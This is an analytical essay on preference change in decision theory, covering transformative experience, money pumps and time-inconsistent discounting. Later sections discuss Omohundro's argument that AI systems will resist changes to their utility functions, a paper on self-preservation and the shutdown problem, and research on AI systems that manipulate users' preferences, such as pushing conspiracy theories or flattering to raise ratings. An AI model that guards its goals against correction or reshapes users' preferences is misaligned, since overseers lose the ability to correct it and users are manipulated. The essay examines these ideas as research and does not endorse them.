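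### Experiences that people can't imagine beforehand

The violinist knew roughly how nursing would change her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people often don't know how an experience will change them. She calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned any other way, such as what it is like to have a child, and also changes her core preferences.

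Paul thinks that people normally make big decisions by imagining themselves in each possible future and judging how it would be to live it. A woman who has never had a child can't do this for parenthood, so she can't assign it a reliable utility or compare its expected utility with that of staying childless. Paul thinks statistics about other parents are too general to show how *she* would find it. Paul also considers choosing by statistics alone inauthentic, because the woman would not be deciding from her own understanding of life as a parent.

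Paul suggests that such a person should instead ask whether she wants to discover what it is like to be a parent and who she would become. Someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit, can want to find out what it tastes like without expecting to enjoy it. But discovery is a limited reason to try something. Prison would also teach most people something new, and hardly anyone thinks that counts much in its favour. Critics also argue that if an authentic choice requires imagining the outcome, a choice to discover something unimaginable can't be authentic.

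Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued in another reply, published in 2015, that a person can learn how good an experience is from testimony and similar experiences, without knowing what it is like. Pettigrew turns this idea into a calculation. If 40 percent of parents who used to resemble the woman rate parenthood at 2 and 60 percent rate it at 4, her expected utility for it is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. The violinist could do the same by talking to nurses. If half of those like her would rate the life at 12 and half, worn out, at 2, the average is 7. Nursing then scores 7.0 in her weighted average, and she should join the orchestra after all. Both calculations require ratings from different people on one scale, which raises the same difficulty as comparing selves.

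Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli (2018) argued that people can sometimes decide without knowing what the experience will be like. Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.40 to whether her partner wants a child, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to how parenthood will feel. Her partner wants a child, and money favours neither side, so its weight is split evenly. Even if the unknown feeling counts entirely against having a child, that option scores 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575, while staying childless scores 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425.

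When Reuter and Messerli asked people how much different considerations mattered in deciding whether to have a child, people often gave so little weight to what the experience would feel like that not knowing it wouldn't prevent a decision. People who already had children gave similar weights, which is some evidence that parenthood doesn't radically change them. But Paul and two colleagues replied that people may give the feeling little weight only because they find it hard to evaluate.

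Paul's claim about imagination can also be tested against studies of how well people predict their own happiness. Mathony and Messerli compared predictions about transformative experiences with predictions about ordinary ones, and found that people were wrong about equally often. If so, people can predict how happy parenthood will make them as well as they can for many events they routinely plan for. But people predict their happiness badly in general, so the two kinds of prediction may just be equally poor. The studies also measured happiness rather than core preferences, and a woman might correctly predict how happy she would be as a mother without knowing what she would come to care about.

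## When an agent's utility function may be treated as fixed

The violinist who expects nursing to change her preferences doesn't violate expected utility theory. Its axioms rule out cycles among the preferences she has at one time, but they allow all her preferences to reverse overnight. Giving her one utility function for her whole life therefore requires a further assumption, that her preferences are stable. The usual defence is that people whose preferences shift can lose money and get nothing in return.

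### Paying to go round in a circle

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent at the time, that together are certain to leave her worse off. The standard example is an agent with cyclic preferences. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She keeps paying to travel but only returns to where she started.

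A woman whose preferences never form a cycle on any one day has a ticket to a July performance of opera B. On Monday she prefers opera A, so she pays $1 to swap. On Tuesday she prefers B again and pays $1 to swap back. She now has her original ticket and $2 less, and has heard no music in between.

If she had known on Monday what she would want on Tuesday, she would have seen that she would end up with B anyway, and kept her money. But foresight doesn't always protect people with cyclic preferences. *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) adapts an example of Wlodek Rabinowicz's in which a tenant in apartment A prefers B to A, C to B, and A with $25 less to C. A rental agency will make her three offers, repeating any she refuses. Working backwards from the last offer, she finds that she will end up in C if she refuses the first offer, and back in A with $25 less if she accepts it. So she accepts,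 although she could have kept A and her $25 by refusing all three.

Someone whose preferences change can lose a little money even if she foresees everything. Suppose the opera-goer has a ticket for A, prefers A on Monday, and knows that on Tuesday she would pay to swap it for B. She might pay 50 cents on Monday to make the ticket non-exchangeable. If she had declined both this option and the swap, she would have had the same ticket and her 50 cents.

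But the opera-goer isn't irrational in the way the traveller is. The traveller's preferences are at fault on any single day, because whichever city she picks, she would rather be in one of the others. The opera-goer, like the Russian nobleman whose gifts cancelled out, acted sensibly by her own standards each time. If two friends who liked different operas shared a ticket and took turns to decide, a ticket dealer could make the same $2 from them, and neither friend would be irrational. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, use the same comparison with separate people to defend agents who know that their later selves will disagree with them. The $2 loss is a reason not to change one's mind idly, but it doesn't show that either day's preference was a mistake.

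### Ranking whole histories

One reply to money pump arguments is that people rank whole histories, not cities or tickets. A family that pays to move to the coast every June and back every September ends each year where it began, but nobody has exploited it, because it prefers a year with a summer by the sea and the moving costs buy one. The traveller might likewise enjoy travelling in a circle.

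But if an agent's preferences can depend on every detail of a history, no series of trades has to count as a loss. One could say that the opera-goer prefers the history in which she swaps twice and has $2 less. The same problem arose with agents who care about their past, since any behaviour fits some fixed ranking of whole lives.

The argument works again once the agent says in advance which features of a history matter to her. If the opera-goer cares only about what she hears in July and how much money she has, two swaps that only lower her bank balance leave her worse off by her own standards. We can also ask her whether she would pay $2 for the swaps themselves. She would say no, unlike the family, which would say it was willing to pay for its moves.

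An agent can rank histories and later change the ranking. On Monday the opera-goer may prefer every history in which she hears A, and on Tuesday every history in which she hears B. The family, by contrast, has a single ranking all year, under which its preferred home depends on the season.

### Who needs stable preferences

Thoma argues that money pumps give a decisive reason for stable, acyclic preferences only to agents who *want* their dispositions to choose to be stable. Thoma first points out that the tenant got the apartment she preferred at each step, so her choices can't be criticised if her preferences between apartments are the final standard. Thoma therefore looks to the simpler desires behind those preferences, such as wanting a good view, a short commute and money. By that standard the tenant did badly, because she has the same apartment and less money.

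But such desires seldom determine a single ranking. A person who wants both a view and a short commute could reasonably put either A or B first. So the tenant can keep her cyclic preferences most of the time and still avoid the loss, by refusing one trade or changing one preference for the occasion. Acyclic preferences also aren't enough to protect her. If she ranks C above B and B above A during the first two trades, and then comes to rank A above C, she makes the same trades as the tenant with cyclic preferences. She needs a ranking that is both acyclic and stable, and her desires for views and commutes don't require one.

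Thoma assumes here that the agent knows which trades are coming. She grants that people who forget old offers or can't predict new ones may make a loss if their preferences shift. That describes nearly everybody, so most people have some practical reason to keep their preferences steady, even if they don't want steadiness for its own sake. The strength of that reason depends on what they stand to lose. The opera-goer would lose a couple of dollars if her preferences shifted, but the violinist could spend thirty years in the wrong career if she never changed her mind.

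### Discounting without changing plans

People can also reverse their plans because of how they discount, even when their tastes are stable. Strotz showed that if the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, an agent must discount at a constant rate to be time consistent.

Let d(k) be the weight an agent gives to a reward *k* days away. Today, a reward on day 11 counts d(11)/d(10) times as much as the same reward on day 10. When day 10 arrives, the two days are one and zero days away, so the ratio is d(1)/d(0). If the two ratios differ, the agent's ranking of some pair of rewards on those days will reverse by day 10. To rule this out for every pair of neighbouring days, the ratio d(k+1)/d(k) must be the same for every *k*, which means the agent discounts at a constant rate.

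Miller and Yampolskiy give an example with weights of 1/(1 + k) for a delay of k days. On Monday an agent compares 16 units on Tuesday with 30 on Wednesday. These are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the weights depend on the agent's age as well. They prove that an agent is time consistent if and only if the weights on future dates always keep their original proportions. Suppose a woman of 20 gives her twenties, thirties and forties weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4. To be time consistent, at 30 she must still weight her thirties and forties in the ratio of 5 to 4, say at 1 and 0.8. Her discount rate isn't constant, since she discounts by half from her twenties to her thirties and by a fifth from her thirties to her forties, but she never has a reason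 to revise her plans. In Drouhin's *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (2019), a person who always cares more about consumption in summer than in winter is time consistent for the same reason, since the weights are attached to calendar dates and don't change as the dates approach.

Lattimore and Hutter also limit how much harm an inconsistency can do. They show that when rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent's loss, measured by its original weights, can't be much more than the total change in its weights over time. Rounding errors are therefore nearly harmless. But small changes can add up. In one case they construct, the weights change by δ at each step, and the agent loses almost δ for every step.

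Large inconsistencies in an agent's preferences over time can be ruinous. Suppose an agent cares only about the present step and the next one, and can collect a single reward worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. Waiting one more step always looks better, so the agent waits forever and collects nothing.

### Three ways of facing a change of mind

A small decision tree from Lattimore and Hutter shows the value of foresight. On day 1, an agent can take 4 units of reward and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, then on day 2 it can take 3 and stop, or take 1 and receive 3 more on day 3. On day 1, the agent weights rewards on the three days by 2, 1 and 2. On day 2, it weights rewards on the second and third days by 3 and 1.

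| Rewards on the three days | Value by the weights of day 1 | Value on day 2 of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 8 | – |
| (1, 3, 0) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 9 |
| (1, 1, 3) | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

A naive agent, which doesn't expect its weights to change, sets out to get the 9. On day 2 it takes the 3 units instead and ends up with a plan worth only 5. An agent that foresees this knows it won't get the 9, so it takes the 4 units at once, for a value of 8.

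An agent that can bind itself may do better still. Paying on day 1 to remove the option of stopping on day 2 is worthwhile at any price below 1, and at a price of 0.5 the agent ends up with 8.5. What Thoma calls a resolute agent would carry out the original plan and get the full 9 without paying, but on day 2 it would have to accept a future worth 6 when it could have one worth 9.

All these comparisons use the day 1 weights. Under the day 2 weights, the naive agent did best by going on, and the agent that bound itself did worse. Choosing between the two sets of weights means deciding how much each self should count.

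Foresight also doesn't always determine a single plan. The agent that kept waiting has two plans that no later self would have a reason to abandon. It can be ready to collect at every odd step and get 1/2 immediately, or at every even step and get 2/3 one step later. Lattimore and Hutter take this as another reason to build agents with consistent weights.

An agent that can rewrite its own preferences can also bind itself to its current ranking by changing its utility function. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that their agent could replace its weights of 1/(1 + k) with 1/(1 + k + m), where *m* is the time since it made the change. If it does this on Monday, then on Tuesday the 16 units get a weight of 1/2 and the 30 get 1/3. The scores are still 8 and 10, so it keeps Monday's ranking and waits.

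### Why an agent might protect its utility function

An agent that foresees a change in its preferences will usually judge the change by the preferences it has now. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that could come to want to burn books. If it would save 100 books by keeping its utility function and none by changing it, the two futures score 100 and 0 under its present function. The satisfaction it would later get from burning books adds nothing to the second score. He concludes that AI systems will generally want to preserve their utility functions. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

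Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different function. It might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the agent might deter attackers by giving itself a visible desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it. He considers the first two unlikely in practice.

A desire for growth is a much more ordinary exception. Suppose an art student wants to live with the pictures she would admire after years of looking at art. She already prefers a future in which her taste develops to one in which it stays the same. She would still refuse a drug that made her love whatever was on her wall, because that change wouldn't come from looking. She has reason to protect her view of how her taste should change, rather than her current taste.

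The argument also fails for an agent that scores each moment by the utility function it has at that moment, because such an agent has a reason to acquire wants that are easy to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that an agent will resist changes to its goals if it evaluates the future by its current ones.

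Even then, protecting a preference may not be worthwhile. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent usually has several goals, and that what helps with one may not help with the whole set. The paper makes this point about self-preservation, but it also applies to preserving preferences. If guarding its love of books would save the agent 10 points' worth of books but lose it 15 points' worth of everything else, the agent should not guard that love.

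Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more radical objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it *has*. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it and leaves the wall unfinished on the second day, but by then she no longer wants it blue.

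In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants the wall blue but gives up something she needs to make it so. The critic is right if Marian has a utility function over outcomes. If a blue wall is worth 1 and an unfinished one 0, then not pressing the button scores 0 by her first-day preferences, whatever she will want on the second day. But someone may want to finish a crossword only for as long as it interests her, and she has no reason to keep herself interested. Omohundro's conclusion holds for agents whose present preferences extend to the time after the change, but some goals don't extend that far.

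### When a helper can change the preferences it serves

An AI system that serves a person may be able to raise its score by changing what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. At each step, the system's action affects both the world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, a rule for scoring what the system does. A designer who only tells the system to maximise total reward hasn't specified which of these functions it should use to score its actions.

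In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates every further showing at 100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and that the system adds up Bob's ratings as they come in.

| Steps in the plan | Total if the system always shows conspiracy theories | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
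| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore does best by converting him. This follows, without anyone intending it, from treating the ratings as if they all came from one fixed function, when the system's own actions determine which version of Bob gives them. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time are in much the same position.

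Sticking to Bob's initial preferences helps if he starts out as a sceptic. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him a believer, and will even draw him back if he loses interest. Following initial preferences can also make a person miserable. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would then rate every step at −10.

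Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer could choose.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make her miserable later |
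| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Can't help her preferences improve beyond that, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how her preferences develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Hers at the current step, ignoring the future | Makes the system less capable, and some manipulation pays off at once |
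| Privileged reward | Those of one reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to know which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

They found that every objective either can reward unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They liken the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when flattery has already had its effect. Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it isn't a general solution because it encourages clickbait, which gets a click immediately and loses the reader's trust later.

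The examples are simple, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The model also can't directly represent what people think about changes in their own preferences. Bob can't tell the system that he is willing to be persuaded by evidence but not by repetition, and the art student couldn't explain what is wrong with the drug. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences. Something of the kind seems necessary, because the same numbers can also describe good influence. If the system had talked Bob into taking up running, which he hated at first and then loved, many people would approve.

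### When a fixed function is safe

A fixed function is a good approximation when preferences can't change much before the consequences arrive, though few people can be confident of that when choosing a career. If no outcome's utility changes by more than ε, the option that is best now will be at most 2ε worse than the best option under the later function. Suppose two holidays are worth 10 and 7 to a traveller, and neither value can change by more than 1 before the trip. If she books the first, she will still prefer it when she travels, because in the worst case the values become 9 and 8.

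Larger changes are harmless if every utility function the person might come to have ranks the same option first. She can then choose by any of them, as long as she uses the same one throughout. For example, an assistant can either help a woman, which she rates at 2, or flatter her, which she rates at 1. Flattery makes her so enthusiastic that she multiplies all her later ratings by ten. She prefers help to flattery both before and after this change. But if her ratings at the time of each step are added up, helping her twice scores 2 + 2 = 4, while flattering her and then helping her scores 1 + 20 = 21.

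When preferences change in a regular way, an analyst can often keep one utility function and make it depend on whatever drives the change, such as the season, the person's age or her past consumption. The wine drinker and the family that moves to the coast are examples. The function is informative only if it predicts new choices, and it can't represent a person who wants to bind her later self.

Treating preferences as fixed requires more caution when the decision-maker can also change the preferences used to evaluate the decision, as when a company makes people want its product. The company could ask people beforehand which changes in themselves they would welcome, and later compare those who used the product with similar people who never did. If the users have changed in ways they had said they didn't want, their present satisfaction is poor evidence that the product was good for them.
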